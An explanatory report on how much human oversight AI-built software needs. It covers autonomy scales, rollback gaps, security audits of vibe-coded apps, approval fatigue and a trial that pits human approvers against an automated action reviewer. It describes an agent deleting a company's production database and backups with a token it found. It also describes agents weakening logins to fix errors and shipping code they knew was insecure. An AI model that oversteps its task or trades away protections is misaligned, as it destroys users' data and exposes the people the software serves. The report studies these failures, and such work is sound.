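# How much human oversight AI-built software needs: automation, user control and accountability

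## What is there to oversee when an AI writes the software?

An AI coding agent is an AI system that can write code, run commands, install packages (ready-made pieces of other people's software) and publish a finished app on the internet. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent on the app-building site Replit. Professional programmers use these tools, and so do non-programmer builders, people without software training whom companies often call "citizen developers". Either kind of user can end up with a working program whose code no person has read. Human oversight means a person's ability to understand, direct, check, stop or reverse what an AI system does. How much of it such a program needs depends first on what there is to oversee.

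*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 security studies, traces AI coding tools from autocomplete that finished single words, to GitHub Copilot, which suggested whole functions, to agents that both write and run code. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for building software by describing it in ordinary language and accepting the AI's code with little inspection or understanding. People soon used the term for almost any software building done by conversation with an AI, and Collins Dictionary made it Word of the Year for 2025. Jha and colleagues use this wider sense, but the narrow one is more useful for a question about oversight because it specifies that the programmer reads little or none of the code.

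Three hypothetical people, none of whom can read code, each ask an AI to write software. The first wants a private expense tracker that runs on a home laptop, where they can enter purchases and see monthly totals. Nobody else will use it, and it won't connect to a bank. The second is a personnel officer with several hundred job applications, who wants a tool that passes each one to an AI model and returns a ranked list. The applicants will never see the tool. The third manages a clinic and wants a public booking site that collects and stores each patient's name, phone number and reason for visiting.

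### One session, from request to publication

The clinic manager's request starts a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's agent. A program around the AI model, which engineers call the harness, combines the request with standing instructions and sends the text to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a "tool call", such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

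The model only produces text, which the harness turns into actions. A person or a program can block an action before the harness carries it out.

Claude Code works in much the same way. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. In its example, a user asks for a fix to some failing tests (small programs that check whether the main one works correctly). The agent might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again. For the booking site, it might propose a plan, then write the pages, install a calendar package, set up a database and test the result. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop in an ordinary session ends when the model judges that it has finished the task or needs more information from the user.

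The remaining step to oversee is publication. Replit takes beginners from building an app with its agent, through testing it in a preview, to publishing it at a web address they can share. Before publication, the agent works with a development database of made-up bookings. Afterwards, the site runs in production, the live version with real users and data, although the step looks small on the screen. According to Replit's *Production databases*, the company keeps the development and production databases separate so that later changes in the editor do not directly alter live records.

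### The code and the actions

A person can check both the code the agent produces and the actions it takes while producing it. Code review means reading and checking the code before anyone uses it. Action approval means a person allows or rejects a single action before the agent takes it.

In April 2026, PocketOS, which runs software for car rental businesses, had an AI agent (the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) working on a routine task in its staging environment, a test copy of the live system. The agent deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups in a single call to the hosting company, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026).

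Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, in effect a password for programs, on the user's machine that gave it access to everything in the account. It used the token to send Railway a short web request to delete a storage volume, and Railway's system carried out the request immediately, as it would have for any script with a valid token. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database; in Abdelwahab's reading, it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Railway is an interested party, but the post admits that users had 48 hours to undo a deletion only if it was made through the company's dashboard, not by direct request. Railway has since recovered the data and closed that gap.

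The agent sent the request that caused the data loss directly to the host, so the request was not part of PocketOS's program. A reviewer could have read the whole program that evening, found no fault in it, and learned nothing about the missing data. Records of an agent's actions are kept outside the program. Claude Code, for example, writes each tool use and its result to a file on the user's machine, which helps explain a loss after it has happened.

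Someone who reviews only an agent's actions can also miss faults in the code it writes. Suppose the clinic's agent writes a page that shows a booking to anyone who types in the booking number. The agent creates a file, runs the tests and publishes the page, and a manager approving each action would have no reason to refuse any of them. To find the fault, someone has to read the code or try the page as a stranger would.

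There is more to oversee in the personnel officer's tool because the finished program also contains an AI model. That model may rank some applicants unfairly even if the code is sound and the agent's actions are harmless. The expense tracker itself can do little damage, but the agent that builds it runs commands on a laptop that may hold family photographs and saved passwords.

### Six levels of autonomy

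An autonomy level is how much an agent may do before a person must approve something. Scales of these levels are older than AI agents. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example that shaped regulation. Jha and colleagues propose six levels for coding agents.

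| Level | What the agent may do | What the human still approves | How far a flaw can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Autocomplete | Suggest the next words or lines in an open file | Every suggestion, before it goes in | The line in progress |
| 1. Guided generation | Write pieces of code in answer to a request | Whether to copy each piece into the project | The piece the user adopts |
| 2. Multi-file editing | Read the whole project and propose edits across it | Each set of edits, in a before-and-after view | The project's code, after acceptance |
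| 3. Tool-using agent | Run commands and tests, install packages, use outside tools | Single commands or risky steps, while supervising | The user's machine, the build server and connected services |
| 4. Autonomous agent | Plan, write, test and submit changes without step-by-step approval | The finished result, such as a proposed change or a published app | Shared systems and production |
| 5. Self-directed agent | Start maintenance and improvements unprompted | The policies that bind the agent, and exceptions to them | Whatever the policies allow |

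Levels 3 and 4 carry a different kind of risk because the agent executes actions itself. Up to level 2 it only proposes them, and a bad proposal has no effect until somebody accepts it. AI models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker who guesses an invented name can register a malicious package under it. At level 2 a person would still have to install that package, but at level 3 the agent may install it, and the attacker's script then runs with whatever access the agent has.

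At level 4 the person no longer sees the steps, only the outcome. This matters most for ordinary bad code, such as the clinic's leaky booking page. At level 3 such a flaw is still in the project, where a reviewer might catch it, but at level 4 it can reach shared systems before anyone has looked. Jha and colleagues rated the worst consequence of 21 kinds of threat at each level, and by their ratings all 21 can reach production from level 4 upwards. These ratings are their own judgement of the worst case and do not measure how often it happens.

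A level describes a way of using an agent, so one product can appear at several. At its most cautious setting, Claude Code asks the user before each edit and command. But Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists "auto mode" as the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the editor VS Code. In that mode, a second AI model reviews actions and allows or blocks them in the user's place. This doesn't fit neatly into the table, because the steps are still checked, but not by a person. Evidence is needed to show whether the model checks them well enough. The clinic manager is in practice at level 4 under almost any setting, because someone who cannot read the code or the commands can judge only the finished site.

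### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, examine the same subject by asking what role the user plays. They take one agent and one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and vary only the user's role.

As operator, the user does the planning and research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a document when asked. As collaborator, the user edits a shared plan, splits the tasks with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time. As consultant, the user has less control. The agent leads and asks for opinions, and the user can comment, pause the work or request changes, but may be unable to take over directly. As approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential step. As observer, the user can only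 read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Jha and colleagues drew on this scheme, but the level numbers differ between the two. Feng's approver, who signs off risky steps, is at level 4, while the same sign-off happens at level 3 on the coding scale. It is therefore safer to refer to the roles by name than by number.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action, while one that can only do arithmetic may run unattended. If they are right, someone still has to decide how much human checking to drop when a model improves. They also point out a weakness in their own scale of autonomy levels. When an agent needs only a simple approval to do something risky, it is about as dangerous as an agent that needs no approval. An approver who accepts every request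 has become an observer, and researchers can measure how often people do this.

### Where a person can step in

Oversight takes the least effort before the work starts. A user or an employer can set limits, such as rules that forbid certain commands. Claude Code applies these "deny" rules in every mode, so they are guardrails in the strict sense, meaning limits that the tool, platform or organisation enforces whatever the user or the agent decides. Users and employers can limit the agent's access too. Railway also offers tokens that open only one project, and one of those would have narrowed what the PocketOS agent could touch. The user can also ask for a plan first. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores and proposes but normally edits nothing until the user approves the plan, and the user can rewrite it before approving it.

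While an agent works, a person can approve its actions one by one or interrupt it. Pressing the escape key in Claude Code cancels the running tool call, and a typed correction reaches the model once its current calls finish. Interrupting works only if somebody is watching and reacts in time, which is hardly possible when a deletion takes nine seconds. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want agents to pause on their own when a real choice arises, so that users don't just accept or reject the result after the agent has carried out the whole plan. They call this steerability and distinguish it from verification, the user's ability to judge whether the result is correct. The distinction is useful for builders who aren't programmers, who can often steer quite well ("make the form shorter") but verify very little.

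Review and rollback, the return to an earlier state, come after the work. Rollback has large gaps. Claude Code takes snapshots of files before it edits them, but Anthropic warns that rewinding does not restore files the agent changed through shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and usually does not restore helper agents' edits. It also cannot reverse actions on outside databases or live deployments. Replit keeps separate histories for the code and the live data, so restoring either one leaves the other unchanged, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. A clinic that wanted both as they stood on Tuesday would have to restore the data, roll back to the matching version of the code and publish again. If a stranger had already copied patient records, no restore could undo that.

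### Control, oversight and accountability

People often use "control", "oversight" and "accountability" as if they always went together. Control is the power to change what the system does by directing it, stopping it or undoing its work. Oversight includes control, as well as the understanding and checking a person needs to know when to use it. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain an outcome and bear its consequences.

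Feng's observer can follow everything the agent does but can't change any of it except by switching the agent off, which amounts to limited oversight and almost no control. The clinic manager has more control, and can order any change to the booking site or take it down in a minute, but has no way of knowing when a page is leaking data. Railway had enough control to restore PocketOS's data, but whether a host is also accountable for such a loss depends on contract and law. People can also be held accountable when they had neither oversight nor control at the time it mattered. If the booking site exposes patients' data, the patients will want an explanation from the clinic, and the manager will have to explain code that nobody there can read.

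## Who builds software with AI now, and how safe is what they build?

People without software training made software long before AI could help them. Office workers have written spreadsheet formulas since the late 1970s, and a workbook full of lookups and macros is effectively a program. Later, low-code tools let staff assemble forms and approval processes from ready-made parts. Both had limits, since a spreadsheet usually stays inside the company and a low-code tool can only do what its parts allow. An AI app builder writes whatever code the request seems to call for, and the user can publish the result online the same day.

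The growth of Lovable, a Swedish company whose website turns written descriptions into web apps, shows how quickly building software with AI has spread. Lovable reported 2.3 million active users in July 2025. By November, its chief executive, Anton Osika, cited nearly 8 million users and 100,000 new products a day, according to Çıtak (2025). The later user figure may include people who signed up and left, so the two aren't strictly comparable. By August 2026, users had created more than 60 million projects, and the platform's apps drew over 900 million visits a month, according to Business Standard's *Lovable's $13.3 billion valuation puts AI coding's SaaS challenge in focus*. A project can be anything from a working shop to an abandoned first attempt. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reports that 80% of builders were "non-technical" and that eight in ten users planned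 to make money from their projects. The Next Web, which reported those figures, noted that nobody had audited them.

These builders no longer have to hire or persuade a programmer. A sales team can build an application to fit the way it works, and a founder can show customers an early version of a product before being able to afford engineers. The clinic manager probably knows the clinic's appointment rules better than any contractor would. In large companies the practice often starts without a decision by management, and an employer can't arrange oversight of a tool it doesn't know about. Constantin (2026), in *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'*, reports a claim by Lovable's co-founder Fabian Hedin that two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use the product, often because staff found it themselves.

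Programmers are also letting AI write more of their code. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. They count a session as vibe coding when the agent wrote at least 99% of the code the developer committed (saved to the project's permanent history). These sessions rose from under 20% of the total in February 2026 to more than 50% in the latest months of the data.

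### Who succeeds with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how well different people direct an agent. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic couldn't ask the users who they were or whether they got what they wanted, so it used an AI model to infer the answers from each transcript.

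The model guessed a user's occupation from the names and structure of the files, the documents the user mentioned, such as legal filings or clinical data, and the user's vocabulary. Anthropic told it not to treat coding as a sign of a coding job, so a lawyer who builds a script to flag missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer. The model could name an occupation in about 70% of sessions. Software and data jobs were the largest group, and management, sales and legal jobs grew fastest among the rest.

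The model also rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. Expertise here means command of the specific task. An accountant who has never used Python rates as an expert if they specify exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong at month-end. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language rates as a beginner.

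Another classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Whether a booking page checks who is asking for a booking will usually be an execution decision, unless the user thinks to ask for the check.

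Anthropic measured success in two ways. A session is a "judged" success if the model rates the user's goal as achieved, based on the whole transcript. A "verified" success also requires at least one piece of concrete evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matches the work, or the user's explicit confirmation.

In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, and people in other occupations 29%. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%, so many of the remaining sessions probably went well enough but left no clear evidence of it. Expertise at the task made more difference than occupation. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above, after controlling for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month, and whether the user had a software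 job. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

The link between expertise and success is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model inferred both from the same transcript. A session that happens to go smoothly, with few corrections from Claude, could make its user seem more expert. Anthropic also sells the product, and it couldn't see whether anyone later used the code. Still, the small gap between occupations suggests that being unable to program is no longer much of an obstacle to getting a program that does what its owner wanted.

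### What "success" leaves out

None of these figures measures security. The clinic's leaky booking page could show all of Anthropic's hard signs. Its tests pass because nobody wrote one in which a stranger asks for someone else's booking, and the manager confirms that the site works because their own trial booking appears correctly.

*Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) cites SusVibes, a 2025 benchmark that scored function and security separately. A leading agent of the time produced working solutions to 61% of 200 tasks, but secure solutions to only 10.5%. The tasks covered 77 known types of weakness, so they may have been riskier than everyday requests, and agents have improved since then. Still, the results show that an agent can be much better at writing working code than secure code.

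One such weakness affected sites that Lovable's users had already published. CVE-2025-48757, an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, describes insufficient row-level security in the databases behind sites that Lovable generated. Row-level security is a set of database rules that control which rows each visitor may read or change. When a web page queries the database directly, those rules may be the only protection against a stranger accessing everyone's records. Here an attacker could access other users' data without logging in, and the entry has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

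The register is a poor guide to how common these flaws are because it mostly covers software that other people install or build on. A clinic's own booking site, for example, would rarely get an entry. *VibeGuard* (2026) reports that researchers at Georgia Tech had traced 74 entries to AI coding tools by 20 March 2026, which is very few compared with the number of projects. Examining the apps themselves gives better evidence.

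### An audit of 200 published apps

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) identified AI-built apps with public code. Apps aren't labelled with how they were made, so the researchers searched the code-sharing site GitHub for traces left by two tools: a settings folder from Claude Code and a hidden tag in Lovable's web pages. They found 74,800 repositories (project folders with their full history). They removed tutorials and projects that were trivial, enormous or poorly documented, which left 38,078. They then kept only projects in which an AI had made the first commit, at least 90% of all commits and at least 90% of the lines of code, which left 9,041 applications. The median application had 8,254 lines of code and went from first to last commit in a little over eight days.

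Of these, 8,695 were web apps, and 984 of those had a working public address. Deng and colleagues drew 200 of the 984 at random. Two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, each audited every app twice under different sets of security instructions, and together they filed 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates and set aside flaws that an AI hadn't introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then traced whether an attacker's input could reach each weak spot and tried to send a harmless probe to the live site. This cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers separately examined each remaining candidate and kept it only if both judged it exploitable, which left 1,186 vulnerabilities.

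Most of those steps guard against false alarms. Two security researchers from outside the project audited 20 repositories, without seeing the reports, to find out what the process had missed. They found nothing new, but with such a small sample the true miss rate could still be as high as 15%. The process also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice app.

Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one exploitable flaw. The median number of flaws in those 182 apps was six. Of all the flaws, 65.77% were rated critical or high in severity and 9.36% low. One app, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large volume of customer information, which is close to the clinic manager's situation. Apps with up to 5,000 lines of code averaged about two flaws each, but they had nearly four times as many per line as the largest apps.

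Broken access control was the largest class, with 339 flaws spread over 64% of the apps. It means that the app lets people see or do things they have no right to, and the clinic's leaky booking page is a case of it. Suppose a patient logs in and opens booking number 1042. In simplified form, the code behind the page might be:

```
booking = find_booking(number)
show(booking)
```

This works for every patient who opens their own booking. It works equally well for a patient who changes 1042 to 1043 in the browser's address bar and reads somebody else's reason for visiting. The repair takes one more line:

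```
booking = find_booking(number)
if booking.patient == logged_in_user:
    show(booking)
```

A login page doesn't solve the problem, because the curious patient has logged in correctly.

Injection, in which the app treats a visitor's text as instructions, affected 54% of the apps, and faulty identity checks affected 51.5%.

### How the flaws got in

For each flaw, two authors read the code, its history and any comments around it, then described how the flaw came about. They sorted these descriptions into eight failure modes.

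| Failure mode | An example from the apps | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules: the agent omits a protection that safety requires but the request does not mention | The agent copies text from an outside service into a page without making it harmless, so an attacker can slip in a script | 658 (55.5%) |
| Demo-oriented design: the agent builds something that only needs to look finished | The agent keeps secret access tokens in the browser in an easily reversible code, with a comment that this is for a demo | 174 (14.7%) |
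| Incomplete change propagation: a protection reaches only part of the app | The agent adds a key check to new functions and leaves 11 older ones open | 110 (9.3%) |
| Function-fix side effects: the agent repairs an error by weakening a protection | To get round a login error, the agent adds a second login with fixed credentials in the code | 100 (8.4%) |
| User-dependent security: the agent relies on the user for a safety step | The agent saves database backups in the project folder, and the user uploads them to a public repository | 72 (6.1%) |
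| Forgotten obligations: a temporary gap stays open | The login code carries a note to add password checking later, and nobody does | 50 (4.2%) |
| Hallucination: the agent relies on something that does not exist | The code calls a non-existent encryption function, and the app carries on without encryption | 13 (1.1%) |
| Insecure instructions: the agent follows an unsafe request | The project's instructions call for a simple letter-shifting cipher to protect a secret key | 9 (0.8%) |

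More than half of the flaws come from requirements that, as far as the authors could tell, nobody had stated. Someone who asks for a booking page is unlikely to add that strangers must not read the bookings, because that seems too obvious to mention and the page works without the restriction. A programmer who knows some security would look for the missing check, but the clinic manager doesn't know there is anything to look for.

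Other flaws were easier to find. The forgotten password check had a plain-English comment next to it that began with "TODO", the usual mark for unfinished work. Searching the project for that word takes no programming skill. The flaws in this group were also unusually serious, with 90% of them critical or high severity.

The researchers reconstructed these causes from the projects' repositories, which rarely include the conversation between user and agent. Some of the "hidden" rules may therefore have been requests that the agent ignored. Users probably gave unsafe instructions in more than the nine cases found, because the researchers could see those instructions only where a file or comment had preserved them.

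### What better prompts, models and harnesses change

Deng and colleagues then tested whether a different setup would have avoided the same mistakes. They took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and had an agent build the same feature again. They varied one thing at a time across eight configurations and ran each configuration three times per flaw, for a total of 1,680 runs. The prompts did not reveal which flaw they were looking for.

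| Setup | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Baseline: mid-range model (GPT-5.6 Terra), short non-expert prompt | 25.7% |
| Prompt adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Harness adds a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Prompt adds a request for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Prompt adds a request that the agent review its own changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
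| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Longer prompt with detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

The most effective change was a phrase that anyone could type. The longer technical prompt nearly doubled the rate. The study concluded from the agents' traces that detailed instructions led the agent to follow the specification more literally and left less room for its own judgement about security. Non-programmers who copy technical wording they don't understand may therefore end up with less secure software. The middle model did much better than the weak one and about as well as the strongest.

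In 22% of the combinations of flaw and setup, three identical runs gave different outcomes, so chance also played a part. In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw came back, the agent acknowledged the risk in its trace but still delivered the insecure code. It often left a warning or a comment instead of fixing the flaw, and someone who understood the warning could have acted on it.

The percentages cover only the flaw the researchers were looking for in each run. An agent that avoided that flaw could have introduced another, so the 11% for the best prompt doesn't mean that 89% of apps made that way would be safe.

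Andročec counted all the flaws in complete apps, on a much smaller scale. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, built six web apps twice, once from a plain prompt and once from the same prompt followed by a list of general security requirements, such as storing passwords only in scrambled form and checking every user's right to access each item. The plain prompts led to 51 confirmed flaws, two of them critical and 11 high-severity. The longer prompts led to 24, none of them critical or high-severity. Each version was built only once and one person judged all the results, so the exact numbers could easily change on a second try. The list was the same for all six apps, so a non-programmer could paste it into any request, or a platform could add it by default. But in the older SusVibes tests, short hints about vulnerabilities barely helped. A full list of requirements may work better than a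 hint, or newer models may make better use of security instructions.

### Would programmers have done better?

Deng and colleagues had no matched group of human-written apps, so the 91% is not evidence that AI, or missing oversight, made anything worse. For reference, they cite OWASP, a non-profit that classifies web security flaws, which found broken access control in under 4% of applications, against 64% in the audit. Deng and colleagues warn that the two data sets differ too much in scope and method for a direct comparison.

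The audit measured how much of the code an AI had written, but not how much of it a person had read. The authors suspect there was little review because the projects moved so fast, which is reasonable but unproven. Some of the builders may have been professionals who checked every file. Whatever checking took place, exploitable flaws still reached the public in about nine out of ten apps, at least among open-source apps that carry traces of these two tools.

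Developers can also write insecure software without AI. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired 159 freelance developers online to write a small web app with user accounts, and told all of them to pay attention to security. One group worked without AI, one with the free version of Google's Gemini and one with the paid version. The researchers gave each working submission one point for each of five common flaws it avoided. The averages were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, and the differences were too small to rule out chance. Of the submissions written without AI, 79% let an attacker plant scripts in a page and 40% stored passwords insecurely. About 19% of those written with Gemini stored passwords insecurely. More experienced programmers wrote safer code. Deng and colleagues did not audit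 hand-written apps by similar developers, which might have done badly too.

Three larger comparisons from 2026 gave different results. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) covers pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, in public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Suspicious code patterns appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and in 4.6% of those from people working in the same repositories. Maintainers later reversed 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin, another agent. These are fairly popular projects, in which an agent works within an existing design on a task that somebody probably chose because it suited an agent. The clinic's booking site has neither advantage. Kraishan's software searched for eight kinds of suspicious text, such as a password written into the code. It couldn't detect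 a missing permission check, which leaves no suspicious text, so it would have missed the largest class of flaws in the audit of 200 apps.

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared code written by people with code that AI models wrote without human help. The models worked from descriptions of 787,562 human-written functions (short, self-contained pieces of code). In Python and Java, the AI versions had more security problems, and more serious ones. In C, where programmers manage the computer's memory by hand and often make mistakes, the AI versions had fewer high-severity problems. Most of the models were older, but when the researchers gave 600 of the most error-prone tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, about a third of its answers had security findings. This comparison matches the task better than Kraishan's does, but testing single functions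 can't show whether a whole app keeps out unauthorized users.

Baumann and colleagues come closest to addressing the question of oversight, because they compared code by how much of it the human had written. They ran an automatic scanner on each project before and after every commit and counted the new security findings.

| Who wrote the committed code | New findings per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|
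| The human, with the agent at most assisting | 0.12 |
| Human and agent together | 0.15 |
| The agent, for at least 99% of it | 0.47 |

Code that a person and an agent write together has almost as low a flaw rate as human code, while code written almost entirely by the agent has a rate more than three times as high. This is consistent with human involvement catching flaws, but the developers chose how to work. They may have left the agent alone on quick new web pages, where scanners find a lot to report, and stayed involved in more careful projects. The rate across all commits is only 0.13, which suggests that nearly all of the lines come from human-only commits. If so, a few very large commits of imported files could make the human rate look better than it is. About 16% of the sessions also come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool.

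Together, the comparisons do not support the general claim that AI writes less secure code than people do. They offer some support for the narrower claim that code a person helped produce tends to be safer than code the agent wrote alone. No one has yet run the experiment that would settle this, in which people build the same apps with and without a competent reviewer.

### How builders judge their own software

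People who build software with AI may not realize that their code is insecure, so they may not ask for help. The best-known early evidence comes from an experiment by Perry and colleagues, published in 2023, with 47 students and professionals. Participants who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but believed their code was more secure. Jha and colleagues still cite this result as a reason for concern about vibe coding.

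Two other experiments had different results. In the same year, Sandoval and colleagues found that AI assistance had only a small effect on security among 58 students programming in C. In a study of 25 participants by Asare and colleagues, those who used GitHub Copilot produced safer solutions to the harder of two problems. The AI models in all three experiments are long out of date, and the participants could program, so the results are weak evidence of how much non-programmers trust current agents. The false confidence may be larger or smaller now.

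Comments from participants in the Gemini experiment suggest one way it could arise. Several experienced developers said they tested what Gemini gave them and corrected it from their own knowledge. Another participant trusted the code because they were "not knowledgeable enough about security implementations" to tell whether it was insecure. Someone in that position can easily mistake a lack of visible problems for safety.

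Being demanding doesn't seem to be enough either. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users corrected, rejected or reported a fault in the agent's work after about 46% of prompts. This rate was about the same whether the agent wrote all of the code or none of it. The agent stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns. Users can object only to problems they notice, so the clinic manager could spend a whole evening correcting the booking form and feel that they had supervised the agent closely, without ever asking who else can open the bookings.

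## How well do people oversee an agent by approving its actions?

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked most subscribers to approve its actions one by one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* compares this practice with the alternatives. A sandbox (an environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach) is safe, but someone has to configure it for every new capability, and a task that needs the internet breaks the isolation. Turning off approval prompts takes no work but provides no protection. The prompts need no setup and appear just before an action takes effect.

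Many developers still rely on approvals to oversee agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, 53% restricted what the agent could access, and 50% required extra human review of high-risk changes.

Asking users to approve an agent's actions protects them only if they read each request, work out what the action would do, notice when it doesn't fit the task, and refuse it. People can fail at any of these steps.

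### Why attention fails

Psychologists studied this kind of job long before coding agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can enlarge the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails. One irony, as restated in *The ironies of human factors* (2025), is that the operator's contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. The operator also gets less practice. Bainbridge wrote that "automation can make the difficult parts of the human operator's task more difficult" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation*, 2020).

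A developer who supervises an agent may see hundreds of commands a day and type almost none, so they have less reason to learn what each one does than if they typed them all. They still have to recognise the one that would delete the wrong database. Better agents don't necessarily make this easier, because fewer failures give the developer less practice at spotting them.

People miss a target more often simply because it is rare. When Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target, misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also appears among radiologists and airport security officers, and that training doesn't remove it. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including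 a second searcher and forced slower responses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that increased detection was short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. That remedy also increased false alarms.

People miss rare targets partly because they stop thinking about the task. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. The searchers had nothing else to do, whereas a permission prompt interrupts someone who is already thinking about something else. However, a command is text that a person can reason about, unlike a faint shape in an X-ray. The experiments therefore suggest the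 direction of the effect for coding agents, but not its size.

Oversight gets worse when people have to approve things again and again, because they start to pay less attention. This is called approval fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were all so similar that "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

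A rested and attentive user can still approve a bad command because the agent's recent commands have been right. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The EU AI Act lists it as something that people overseeing high-risk systems should watch for. A break may help a tired reviewer, but automation bias needs a different remedy.

Even a careful reader can't judge some requests from the prompt alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was too uninformative (a few reports involved both problems). Prompts typically show a command but not its effects. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine,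 but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that script contains. The short web request that deleted PocketOS's database might not have alarmed anyone who didn't know the hosting company's commands.

### A trial with one dangerous prompt

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if approved. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, the AI model that decides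 in the user's place in auto mode.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only six that they refused.

| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 | 910 |
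| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the person and the reviewer allowed it, they would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. Asking a person about every action would have stopped about one more dangerous command in every 175.

If the two checks were unrelated, testers would have caught the reviewer's misses at their usual rate of 13.6%, stopping about 16 of those 116 commands instead of six. Some commands probably look harmless to both people and AI models, which would make a person a poor backup for the reviewer on the commands it misses.

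Letting users overrule the reviewer could even make things worse. If they could approve any blocked command, and did so as readily as these testers, 800 of the 937 would run. Users would presumably look harder at a command if they knew the reviewer had blocked it, but the trial didn't test that.

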